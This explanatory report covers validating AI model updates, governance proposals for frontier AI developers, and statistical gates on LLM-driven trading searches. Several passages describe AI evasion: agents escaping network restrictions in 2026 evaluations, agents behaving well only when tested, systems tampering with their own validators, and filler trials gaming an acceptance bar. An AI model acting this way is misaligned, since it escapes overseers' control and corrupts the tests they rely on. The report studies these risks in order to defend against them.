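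2. After training, the operator runs the old and new models on the same traffic.
3. The operator counts how often their decisions differ on inputs outside the envelope. The underlying rate is the update's leakage.
4. After each input, or each small batch, the operator recalculates an upper bound on the leakage, and certifies the update once the bound falls to a chosen limit, such as 5 percent.

The test only compares two models, so nobody needs to know the correct answers. The developer has to commit to the envelope first, or it could define the envelope to include whatever changed. The bound in step 4 also has to allow for repeated checking. In simulations of updates that leaked exactly 2 percent, an ordinary bound recalculated every five inputs wrongly certified 33 percent of them, compared with 0.05 percent for the method Usama and Qadir used. If no decision outside the envelope changes,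 their method can certify a 2 percent limit after 451 inputs.

A limit on the total number of changed decisions would not be a substitute, because it would also count the intended changes. One update trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, which made up 18.4 percent of the traffic. The update changed 22.1 percent of the decisions on those questions, so 4.1 percent of all decisions would have changed even with no leakage.

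The first update also changed 9.9 percent of decisions outside medicine. Accuracy there rose by 1.1 points overall, which hid that 7.7 percent of the answers had switched between right and wrong. A second update taught the model to file science and technology news under business, but 90 percent of the decisions it changed were not about classifying news. Business was always option C in the training examples, and the model had partly learned to choose C.

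None of these updates, trained with the LoRA method and no added safeguard, could earn even a 5 percent certificate. Usama and Qadir then added anchoring, a penalty during training for departing from the old model's decisions on ordinary, unlabelled prompts. With a moderate penalty, leakage fell from 9.9 to 3.3 percent for the medical update and from 21.8 to 1.6 percent for the news update. On the two main models, all six anchored medical, legal and news updates earned a 5 percent certificate after 200 to 1,750 inputs. The news update kept its intended effect, while the medical one lost part of a small gain on Qwen.

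The certificate suits a bank that wants to know whether a narrow update stayed narrow. It does not establish that the changes inside the envelope are good, so the bank has to test those separately. It is also an average, so an update can have low leakage overall and still change nearly every decision on one rare kind of input.

Leakage also adds up over repeated updates. Usama and Qadir prove that the total drift outside all the declared envelopes is no more than the sum of the separate leakages. If each certificate allows 5 percent leakage, the guaranteed limit reaches 100 percent after 20 updates, or less than five months of weekly retraining. Actual drift may be much smaller, but the bank would need to compare the current model directly with an early version to know.

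### Conditions nobody simulated

The guarantee in continual validation covers only the scenarios the validator simulates. Sun and colleagues describe a version that copies the reference analysis when a study's sample size is one used in the tests, and returns "yes" at every other size. It would pass on the fixed scenarios but be useless elsewhere.

They address this by freezing the version and then drawing extra scenarios at random. With 580 random scenarios at the first update, and more at later ones, the method can cover all but 1 percent of the range of conditions, though this adds another 0.5 percent of lifetime risk. When they used random scenarios in the drug experiment, the validator rejected twelve updates that raised the false-positive rate at untested sample sizes, and the agent kept 79 percent of attainable power.

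Someone still has to specify the range, however. In the main drug experiment, the admitted versions stayed within 5 percent on at least 666 of 690 conditions that no method had simulated. The exceptions, which reached 5.8 percent, came from two datasets in which volunteers' responses affected whether they dropped out. That is reassuring for a well-understood type of study, but less so for lending, where a bank would have to simulate how applicants it has never accepted would repay in a recession unlike the last one. If its assumptions about them are wrong, every version could pass a correctly run test that simulates the wrong conditions.

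The proof also assumes that an agent cannot tell simulated cases from real ones. Sun and colleagues note that data resampled from past studies can contain traces, such as repeated subjects, that real data lack. An agent that detected these traces could behave well only in the tests.

### Goals without an error rate

Continual validation can control any risk for which the validator can calculate a valid upper bound, such as false positives. But many of an agent's tasks have no agreed error rate. One such task is writing a development report, which a bank wants to be candid and to mention what matters. A validator could measure part of this by planting known faults in the data and counting how often the report omits them, but the guarantee would not cover faults that nobody thought to plant.

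Change envelopes have a similar limitation. They work when a model chooses among a few options, but Usama and Qadir could not certify any update on open-ended chat. Even without an update, processing the same prompts in different batches changed the substance of 11 to 21 percent of the model's responses, so normal variation exceeded any useful limit.

The guarantee limits false positives but not false negatives. A lending agent could therefore stay within its limit while rejecting more and more good customers, unless the bank set a separate limit on wrongful rejections, ideally for each group of applicants.

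### A system that can change its own validator

The guarantee holds even against a hostile developer, provided the developer cannot interfere with the test. Suppose a self-revising system keeps its failed attempts out of the count. Each bad version would then have up to a 0.24 percent chance of passing, the same as the first update, and the chance that at least one of 50 bad versions passes could reach about 11 percent, rather than the promised 0.5 percent. The system could do more damage by removing a difficult scenario, such as the recession year in the earlier example, or by getting the test data before the validator freezes the version.

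Tampering after approval can matter just as much. If an agent with a 4.5 percent false-positive rate is allowed to run ten times on the same case and keep any yes, its false-positive rate could rise to as much as 37 percent. Sun and colleagues therefore allow only one binding run per case. They also require an agent's memory to stay frozen between updates, because an agent that learns from each case becomes a new version every time.

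A bank can enforce these conditions by keeping the simulator, the random seeds and the count of attempts on a system that the agent cannot write to. That protects the validator from the agent, but people will sometimes need to change the validator, for instance to add a scenario after an unexpected loss. A change that loosens or replaces the validator's tests should get a full independent review, because the proof covers updates to the agent but not changes to the rules for accepting those updates.

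## Proposals to apply model risk management to frontier AI developers

Regulators have expected banks to employ validators since at least 2011, so a bank that wants to loosen the tests on a self-revising system can ask its validators for an independent review. Frontier AI developers face looser expectations, although their models already help to build the next ones. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies, and OpenAI's Sol model helped to post-train a smaller model. Three main proposals would apply the banks' methods to these developers. They differ mostly in who would do the checking: the developer's internal auditors, outside auditors with access to confidential information, or a government body that monitors all the developers together.

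### What developers could take from banks

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) covers complex models in safety-critical work and borrows the model inventory, risk tiers, board accountability and independent validation from banking. Each needs some adapting to fit an AI developer.

The inventory would have to include models that no customer uses. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) points out that developers often use models internally before releasing them, including the most capable versions, and that most rules apply only at release. Serious harm can come earlier. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got round network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but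 did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and eventually found four incidents in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. An inventory of released products would have missed all these incidents.

AI developers should also assign risk tiers differently from banks, based on a model's permissions and what it helps to build. A bank looks at how much of its business depends on a model. By that measure, an AI developer's public chatbot would be in the top tier. But a coding model with 300 users, all of them employees, may deserve a higher tier than the chatbot if it can edit the code that trains the next model.

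Banks generally validate a model before first using it. The equivalent for a developer is to validate a new model before employees connect it to internal systems, which may be months before release.

Outside supervision is the oldest of these ideas. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggested that supervisors could revoke a developer's licence, as financial regulators can. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) added that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices, as some do at large banks.

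### Internal audit and the three lines

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) made an early and detailed case for giving developers internal audit, the third line of defense in banks. Research and product teams would form the first line, and risk, security and compliance teams would form the second. Internal auditors would check whether the first two lines were working and report to the board of directors instead of senior managers.

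A developer might forbid internal use of a new model until the safety team has tested it. Auditors could pick 30 recent models from the inventory, compare the date each was first used with the date it was tested, and find that employees began using six of them before the test. The auditors would then tell the board that the rule isn't working, which the managers who broke it might not have reported themselves.

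Schuett argued that internal audit would give the board a more accurate picture of the company's risks, expose ineffective practices, and give whistleblowers someone to contact. In other industries, studies associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These are correlations, though, and well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors.

Schuett also named three limits: audit slows work down, senior managers can capture it, and it depends on whether the auditors can recognise an ineffective practice. The third limit is a bigger problem at an AI developer than at a bank. An auditor can easily confirm that a safety test took place on time, but experts still disagree about which tests are effective.

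The three lines do not by themselves give anyone the power to refuse a model. In the general version that Schuett describes, the first line is ultimately responsible for managing risk, while the second supports, monitors and challenges the first line. Banks add a rule that risk staff must approve important models. A developer that adopted the three lines without that rule would lack effective challenge, because its risk staff could criticise a model but not block it.

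Rosenbacke and colleagues would fill this gap by assigning a named person to every consequential decision and requiring a written record before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse the decision. The objector's pay and promotion could not depend on the decision going ahead. The record would also cover early choices, such as which training environments the company filtered and which incidents it classed as minor, because a release is only the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions.

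### Outside audits at four levels

Internal auditors still work for the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors with deep access to confidential information verify developers' claims about safety and security. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because even a sound test of one model can mislead. Auditors may test a version that differs from the one customers get, or approve a well-protected public product while the company leaves its training systems exposed.

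The proposal has four levels of assurance, which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusion. Brundage and colleagues say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | The system's outputs, some internal documents, and the company's statements about training | Undisclosed training runs; practice that differs from the documents | $300,000–600,000 |
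| 2: moderate | Months | Samples of training logs, part of the training data, computing records, records of decisions, and staff | Undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment; problems outside the samples | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | All models, the training data, and any process or decision | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
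| 4: very high | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, but that level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

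That timing matters for automated model-making because auditors would not review major training runs as they happen, or have a good chance of detecting an undisclosed one, until level 3. At level 1, they largely have to believe what a company says about how it trained a model. At level 2, they can check samples.

The proposed timetable fits fast-changing models better than a yearly review. Auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A training run, a round of post-training, a release or an incident could trigger an extra review, and software would monitor behaviour that changes daily. Auditors would state the conditions each conclusion relies on, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions no longer held. For example, an auditor who certified a model assuming it could not edit training code would have to review it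 again once it could.

But these auditors would only give an opinion, and a company could still go ahead with its model. If the company refused them access without a good reason, they could assume the worst and report on that basis. The consequences for the company would come from insurers, investors and government buyers.

### Buffers for the whole industry

A developer, like a bank, cannot examine its competitors' models. Mehta's proposal is therefore "macro-prudential", a term bank regulators use for controls on risks that build up across an industry. It borrows from Basel III, the international rules regulators agreed on after the 2008 crisis, which require banks with riskier assets to hold more capital.

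A government coordinator would collect reports of dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs that a model was avoiding oversight, and pass each one to a group of experts with a response prepared in advance. If the same trick for defeating a model's safeguards worked at two companies within a short period, the coordinator could warn the others.

Three measures would then determine how strict a model's controls should be. Effective compute-at-risk estimates how much damage the model could do:

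effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model, adjusted for how effectively the developer used it. A compares the model's autonomy with that of the most autonomous system so far, and R compares its reach with that of the most widely deployed one. Both A and R run from 0 to 1. An internal model with C = 100, A = 0.8 and R = 0.05 scores 4. If it then writes the training data for a public model, R could arguably rise to 0.5 and the score to 40. Someone has to decide whether the internal model's reach includes the public model's users, and when one model helps train another, that decision matters more than the rest of the formula.

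The second measure, cumulative red-team hours, counts the time experts spend trying to make the model fail:

weighted hours = the sum of (hours × independence × access)

Mehta suggests an access weight of 1 for testers who can examine the model's internals, and 0.4 for those who can only query it through an interface with generous limits. If a developer's own staff have an independence weight of 0.3 and spend 2,000 hours with full access, they contribute 600 weighted hours. Outside testers who spend 1,000 hours on the interface contribute 400, and would contribute 1,000 with full access. The developer therefore gets more credit for giving outside testers full access (600 weighted hours) than for adding 1,000 hours of internal testing (300).

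The third measure, an alignment robustness score between 0 and 1, reflects how consistently the model behaves safely under hostile prompts and during long tasks.

A high score for possible damage, little testing or inconsistent behaviour would bring tighter controls, such as network isolation, fewer tools, slower deployment and more independent audits. Controls would normally follow trends over the past few weeks or quarters, but would tighten at once if a model crossed a dangerous-capability threshold declared in advance. They would also tighten for everyone when the whole industry advanced unusually fast, as judged mainly by growth in effective compute-at-risk across the largest developers. The coordinator would have to respond publicly to that growth but could decide how far to act.

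Because the proposal measures autonomy and reach against the industry's leader, a model's score can fall while the model remains just as dangerous. If a rival releases a system with twice the current leader's autonomy, A for the model above drops from 0.8 to 0.4 and its score halves. The leader's own autonomy score is always 1, however autonomous it becomes. The proposal also tracks threshold crossings and benchmark results, which would catch some of the growth in the leader's autonomy, but an absolute scale would be safer.

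Mehta lists seven ways the scheme could fail. Developers could capture the regulator, or a government could use the reports to coerce developers. Compliance costs could entrench large companies, countries could adopt the rules unevenly, and strict rules could lead developers to work in secret. Companies could also race to pass a milestone before controls tightened, or improve their measurements without reducing the risk.

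Mehta considers the last of these the most important structurally, and banking has a direct precedent. Banks chose favourable assumptions in their own models to reduce the capital they had to hold, so regulators set a floor. If the standard method puts a bank's risk-weighted assets at $100 billion, the bank's own models cannot bring the figure below $72.5 billion. The proposal would similarly make developers publish a standard score beside their own. However, a floor helps only if the standard calculation is sound. Bank regulators could calibrate theirs against decades of losses, but nobody has yet tried Mehta's measures on a real developer.

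Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with Basel is flawed in other ways. Accountants can't verify capability as they can a quantity on a balance sheet. Markets don't continually reprice a developer's risk, AI advances within weeks or quarters, and no central bank could reverse the spread of a misaligned system. The measures could therefore look rigorous without being so. Reporting shared weaknesses seems useful even if the formulas fail, and would be a more promising place to start.

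### What current policies and laws require

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law signed in September 2025, covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must publish a framework that covers how they manage catastrophic risk from this use, and must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of that risk. The framework must also cover their use of outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to hire any or to get state approval before employees use a model.

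The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them adversarially and report serious incidents. Some duties begin during development, but Mehta notes that tools a developer never intends to market remain largely outside the rules. A model built only to write training code could therefore be exempt, even if the rules cover the public model it helps to build. A voluntary code of practice, finalised in July 2025, explains how providers can comply. It asks them to use qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when they cannot find any.

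Both regimes leave the method of assessment open. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) says that the European code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts don't agree on what that means. A bank examiner can at least compare a validation report with established practice.

Developers' own policies have moved towards reporting. Mehta writes that a February 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced commitments to pause or halt with published safety roadmaps and risk reports. A later version, 3.3, took effect in May. OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement is based on what a model can do, not on which parts of its successor it has built.

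Some developers want stricter rules. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's June proposals, proposes adding regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator to what California and New York require. Amodei also asked for compulsory federal tests for risks that include loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a White House accord in which companies have since pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Neither the state laws nor the pledge lets an outsider refuse a model's internal use, so outside assessors can only report their findings.

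### When a model helps to train its successor

Consider an invented developer whose current model, A, will write most of the training code and 10 million training examples for its successor, B. Under the banks' principles, validators would need different evidence at five points:

1. Before A gets access to the training code, validators need its inventory entry, its permissions, its record of incidents, and test results from the same tools and instructions it will have on the job. They also confirm that A cannot edit the tests that B will have to pass.
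2. Before the main training run, they need the code with every change marked, and a record of which model wrote each example, from which instructions, and what the filters removed. They fix the tests and pass marks for B now, while nobody knows how it will do.
3. During training, they need saved copies of B from several stages, a log of changes to code and data, and records of computing use that would reveal runs outside the plan.
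4. Before employees use B, they need B itself, including a version without its safeguards, and enough time to run tests that A neither wrote nor saw.
5. Before B starts work on its own successor, they review it again, because it has acquired a more consequential use.

Reading a sample of the data would not be enough. If 500 of A's 10 million examples teach something harmful, a random sample of 10,000 has a 39 percent chance of including at least one. A validator might also read a harmful example and see nothing wrong with it, as with subliminal learning, so the record of which model wrote it is more useful.

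Validators could also ask for two small trial versions of B, one trained on A's examples and one on examples from an unrelated model, and compare them on subjects the examples did not cover. A difference would be a good reason to stop, but finding none would be weaker evidence for continuing, since a trait might appear only in the full-sized model or under instructions nobody tried.

The comparison in the fourth step needs a fixed reference. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that some developers measure a new model's risk against their own previous model. If each generation is allowed to fail a safety test 5 percent more often than the last, the failure rate can rise by 63 percent over ten generations while every model passes the comparison. Comparing B with an early model as well as with A would reveal the increase.

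Time is a harder constraint. Suppose a developer can build a successor, B, in eight weeks but needs twelve to validate it. If B starts building its own successor immediately, it will finish four weeks before the validators finish with B. If it has to wait for them, each generation takes 20 weeks instead of eight. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish both times. This wouldn't slow developers down, but it would let outsiders see when a developer had chosen to build models faster than it could validate them.

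At a well-run bank, risk staff could refuse approval at any of these points. The developer would need to give its head of validation the same power in writing, let only a named executive overrule a refusal, and send every overruled refusal to the board. Refusal costs the least at the first two points. By the fourth, the company has paid for the whole training run and so has a strong reason to use the result.

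Outsiders have less influence. A level 1 auditor would have only the company's account of the training. A level 2 auditor could check samples of the logs and data but might arrive after the run. A level 3 auditor could follow the decisions as they happened and withdraw a certificate, but only the company could stop the run. Mehta's coordinator could call for tighter controls, though the scheme would be voluntary at first.

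### Where the comparison with banks is weakest

The invented bank could compare its scorecard with 80,000 past accounts, but nobody can backtest an estimate of the chance that a model helps cause a catastrophe, because no such catastrophe has happened. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, accept that a risk model of this kind cannot be validated in the usual way.

They suggest validating parts of the risk model. Researchers could run a trial in which some novices attempt a hacking task with an AI model and others without, then compare the difference with what the risk model assumes. They could also vary each uncertain input to see which ones change the risk estimate, and list the evidence for each assumption. These checks help, but they don't establish that the risk model combines its parts correctly. If an attack has five steps and an AI model has a 50 percent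 chance of completing each, its chance of completing all five is about 3 percent when the steps are independent. The chance could be as high as 50 percent if the same ability determines success at every step. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence, although AI capabilities tend to rise together.

The lack of loss history matters less for the ordinary parts of validation. A reviewer can already establish whether A could edit B's tests and whether the logs are complete. The incidents of 2026 also include near misses to learn from, if developers document them well.

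Banks have a reason to care about model risk even without a regulator, since bad loans reduce their own earnings. Nagaraj and Lee describe model risk management as suited to decisions where the institution itself bears the consequences of errors. A frontier AI developer may bear only a small part of the harm its models cause. One standard way to set a risk limit is based on how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability, which leaves out harm to others.

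Other industries define risk limits in terms of harm to people. Ziosi and colleagues cite British nuclear regulation, which treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for each plant as unacceptable and below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which leave out the likelihood and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues treat the choice of better limits as an open problem. Even with better risk estimates, a developer would have no obvious right to decide how much risk the public should accept.

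Reviewers are also scarce. Jackson and colleagues found that few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, and their participants doubted that AI evaluators could keep up. Money may help, and Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). But Jackson and colleagues warn that an organisation should not both provide services to a developer and audit it, which rules out some of the organisations best placed to do the work. Developers would have to reserve full reviews for the models that matter most, as banks do.

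Frontier AI developers also have no equivalent of a bank examiner. Julie Andersen Hill, dean of the University of Wyoming's law school and an expert on bank regulation, told CNBC that examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force out managers or, in extreme cases, close it. The evaluators that developers have invited in can only investigate and report, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. Hill also conceded that examiners have failed to prevent major bank failures. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that banking supervision itself began by agreement among banks, and that legislators made it binding only later. That is a reason to start with voluntary measures, but the AI developers' agreement might not last until legislators act.

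Nobody agrees on how large a change in a model should trigger another review. Financial auditors have thresholds for what counts as material, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no equivalent. Jackson and colleagues would update an assessment whenever the evidence changes substantially, not only on fixed dates. Their triggers include a new kind of attack, a failed assumption or a much more capable model, but "much more capable" still needs a definition.

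A developer could begin by requiring a new review whenever a model gains permission to edit training code, loses a safeguard or starts writing data for a successor. It could detect these changes from its access records, without measuring capability. This policy would miss a model that became more capable while its permissions stayed the same, so the developer would still need to test each model at regular intervals.

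## Can statistical tests keep up with automated strategy search?

A test becomes easier to pass when software can try thousands of candidates and submit only the best one. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in trading, where every strategy has a simple score, the Sharpe ratio, and a backtest takes almost no effort to run. The same effect makes it important to know how many signals from Man Group's AlphaGPT the committee turned down, a number missing from accounts of the system.

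### Why the best of many backtests looks good

A backtest score reflects both skill and luck, and only the skill can last. Picking the highest of 100 scores therefore means picking partly for luck. If none of the strategies has any skill, the highest score is due entirely to luck.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction that starts by asking how good the winner should look in that case. The best Sharpe ratio to expect from luck alone is approximately

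SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

- N is the number of independent trials, meaning strategies tested.
- V is the variance of the trials' Sharpe ratios, so √V is their standard deviation.
- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, for example, because 99 percent of the curve lies below 2.33.
- γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. Both come from the mathematics of extreme values.

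The part in square brackets is how many standard deviations above average the luckiest trial should land. For 100 trials it is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53. If the trials' Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, luck alone should produce these winners:

| Trials | Standard deviations above average | Best Sharpe ratio from luck alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.3 |
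| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.9 |

A blog post, *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), checked the formula by simulating 100 strategies with no skill and a standard deviation of 1. The formula gives an expected best score of 2.53, and the best scores in the simulations averaged 2.50.

A Sharpe ratio of 1.2 would be impressive if only one strategy had been tested, but luck alone should produce a higher one after 100 trials. The ratio expected from luck rises slowly with the number of trials. It is less than two and a half times as high after 10,000 trials as after 10, so a very good strategy can still stand out.

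The second step measures how convincingly the winner beats SR₀:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − γ₃ × SR + ¼ × (γ₄ − 1) × SR²)]

DSR is the deflated Sharpe ratio, T is the number of returns in the backtest, and SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio. SR and SR₀ are both measured per period (per day, for daily returns). The skewness, γ₃, is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis, γ₄, is high when extreme returns are common. Researchers usually want a DSR of at least 0.95.

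The blog post's example is a strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days, chosen from 100 trials whose Sharpe ratios had a variance of 0.5. Its returns include occasional heavy losses, and its DSR is 0.90. With normally distributed returns, the DSR would have been 0.94. A DSR of 0.90 means that a strategy whose true ratio was only SR₀ would produce a backtest this good about 10 percent of the time. The post wrongly describes the 0.90 as the probability that the strategy has a positive Sharpe ratio. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this kind of confusion among five common errors, along with failing to adjust for multiple tests.

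All of this treats the trials as independent, and an automated search tends to produce many variations on a few ideas. One way to estimate the effective number of trials is

effective trials = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the strategies' returns. With a correlation of just 0.1, 100 trials count as about 9, and the threshold in the table falls from 1.3 to about 0.8. Using the full count is therefore the stricter choice. *VST* (2026), which picked its best 20 portfolios from 852 correlated ones, kept the full count and called the result an upper bound. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) uses an effective count instead. But similar strategies also have similar scores, which reduces V and lowers the threshold, so correlation doesn't always make the test stricter.

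### A search corrected after it ended

Eray Gençay, an independent researcher in Germany, applied the correction to a language model's search in *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.1 composed 100 trading strategies for large American stocks from a list of approved components. Every backtest had to go through the same software, which logged 102 trials in total. The model could use only data from 2017 to 2021, and Gençay kept 2022 to 2025 aside as out-of-sample data.

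The best strategy traded against recent price moves, taking trading volume into account. Its Sharpe ratio for 2017 to 2021 was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks in equal amounts. After 102 trials, the luck threshold was 1.21 and the DSR was 0.86, so the strategy failed the test. The out-of-sample results supported that conclusion, as the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18 and it returned 4.7 percent in four years, compared with 40.8 percent for the equal holding. The Sharpe ratio of Claude Sonnet 5's best strategy fell from 0.44 to −0.33 out of sample.

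In a second experiment with 39 exchange-traded funds, a plain index fund passed these tests, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 1.53 for its out-of-sample Sharpe ratio. But the tests need a lot of data. The t-statistic, the usual measure of statistical strength, is roughly the Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 therefore needs about eleven years of out-of-sample returns to reach the conventional standard, a t-statistic of 2. A well-documented strategy of following price trends returned 55 percent over nine years and still failed the tests. A portfolio with random weights made 23 percent over the same period, so a profit on new data is weak evidence of skill.

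### Moving the correction inside the search

In that study, the correction came after the search had finished. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, published in November, moved it inside, so that the search's own trials set the standard each new strategy must meet:

1. A language model proposes a strategy, and software backtests it on the years the search may use.
2. The software adds the score to the log and recalculates the acceptance bar. The bar is SR₀, based on the number and spread of all the trials so far.
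3. The strategy becomes the current choice only if it beats both the best earlier score and the bar.
4. A language model acting as a critic reviews the result and guides the next proposal.
5. When the search stops, the software checks the current choice against the final bar. If it fails, the search reports that it has nothing to certify.

This creates a loophole. A trial with an average score adds one to N, which raises the bar slightly, but it also reduces the spread, which lowers the bar by more. Gençay shows that one such trial changes the bar by a proportion of about

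−(1 ÷ 2N) × (1 − 1 ÷ ln N)

which is negative once there are more than two trials. The effect of a single trial is small, about 0.7 percent after 50 trials, but filler adds up. Suppose a search has run 30 trials with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the bar is 1.04, and its best strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 0.9. If it now runs 30 more strategies that all score exactly the average, the standard deviation falls to 0.35 and the bar to 0.82. The strategy that failed now passes, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

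Gençay tested two defences: a floor under the variance, set at 0.12 from the logs of earlier searches, and a bar that never falls. In the example, the 30 filler trials would bring the variance almost exactly to the floor, and any more would start to raise the bar again. When Gençay inserted 30 filler trials into twelve recorded searches, the unprotected bar fell by a median of 0.18 and the one with a variance floor by 0.05. The bar that never falls did not move, but it still somewhat discourages bold ideas, because an unusual score can raise it permanently.

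The loophole is also why Gençay counts every trial at full weight. Counting only the effective number of independent trials would make the loophole worse, since near-copies would reduce both the count and the spread. By one measure, about 100 trials in these searches amounted to only 6 to 8 independent strategies, and using the full count raised the threshold by 0.19 to 0.36.

Models may not exploit the loophole on their own. When GPT-4.1's critic could see a bar that was able to fall, 69 percent of its candidates were near-copies of earlier ones. The share was 64 percent when the visible bar could not fall and 65 percent when the critic could not see the bar. Gençay had predicted this pattern, but with three runs per setting, differences this small could easily be chance.

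In the main comparison, Gençay used GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 to run 37 searches with the bar and 16 without it. Most used the same American stocks, and the rest used exchange-traded funds. With the bar, 36 of the 37 searches certified no strategy, while all 16 searches without it reported one. On the American stocks, the strategies reported without the bar had a median out-of-sample Sharpe ratio of −0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.38 for Claude. In all 53 searches, the 95 percent confidence interval for the chosen strategy's out-of-sample Sharpe ratio included zero. Even the one certified strategy, which scored 0.58, had an interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

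A certificate is weaker evidence of skill than it might seem, because a strategy only has to beat the *expected* best score from luck. With 100 independent trials and no skill, the winner would do that about 44 percent of the time. The August winner scored 1.69 against a threshold of 1.21, so it would have earned a certificate under the November rule. In practice the gate was stricter than the 44 percent figure suggests, probably in part because the trials were so similar.

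The 36 rejected searches may still have found something of value. The confidence intervals extend about 0.9 on either side of each estimate, so a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 would usually be indistinguishable from zero. Gençay also did not test the gate on a strategy known to work, so the study cannot show how often the gate rejects a good one.

An honest search of 100 candidates cost about $1.80 with GPT-4.1 or $6.80 with Claude Sonnet 5 and took between 28 and 80 minutes. Three of the 37 searches with the bar followed a different rule and stopped once the bar had stayed at or above the best score for three trials in a row. They ended after 8 or 9 trials, cost about 10 cents each, and certified nothing.

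The low price is also a problem because each search starts a new log. Someone who wants a certificate can keep running searches until one succeeds, which would cost about $70 if one in 37 succeeds.

### Data that a search can use only once

Gençay makes the test stricter as a search goes on, whereas *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) relies mainly on restricting access to the data. Henry Zhang, also an independent researcher, built a system in which a language model proposes trading rules and fixed software judges them. It divides past data into three periods, for discovery, validation and a final holdout. Before the first result, the software freezes the rules, the costs and the number of trials. No more than three candidates reach validation. The holdout can be used only once, and the software permanently records that use before opening it, so a crash afterward still counts. Each log entry contains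 a code calculated from the previous entry, so anyone who checks the log can detect a deleted or altered trial.

The most useful result was a trading rule that failed on the holdout data. A language model found the rule, which was to sell options on a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index on Mondays and Tuesdays, with the options expiring the same day. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.94 in discovery and 3.34 in validation, but fell to 0.26 on the holdout, and its average profit per trade dropped by about 90 percent. It passed eight of the nine holdout checks but had to pass all nine. A firm that approved strategies on validation results would have put it into use.

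Zhang ran about two dozen such campaigns, and two findings survived: shares with more trading away from public exchanges later do worse, and the biggest losers on days when the whole market crashes tend to recover. These are more encouraging than anything the language models found in Gençay's studies. But if each campaign had a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, about one would do so on average. The crash-day finding also came from a campaign meant to show the opposite, that such moves continue, so it deserves a test on new data.

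The checks also missed several errors at first. One options strategy passed validation although 56 percent of its profit came from the market's rise. In another campaign, buying after a 20-day fall and buying after a 20-day rise both passed, because almost any buying rule made money in those years. Another rule used trading volume to "predict" prices in the same period. Zhang had to notice each fault and add a check for it, as a human validator would.

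### Whether published studies meet the standard

Zhang's *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026) examines how often other researchers take these precautions. It covers 91 papers, mostly on language models that trade or look for signals, and 75 of the papers include a trading test. Zhang fixed the list of papers, the questions and five predictions before starting. Language models then answered the questions and supported each answer with a quotation.

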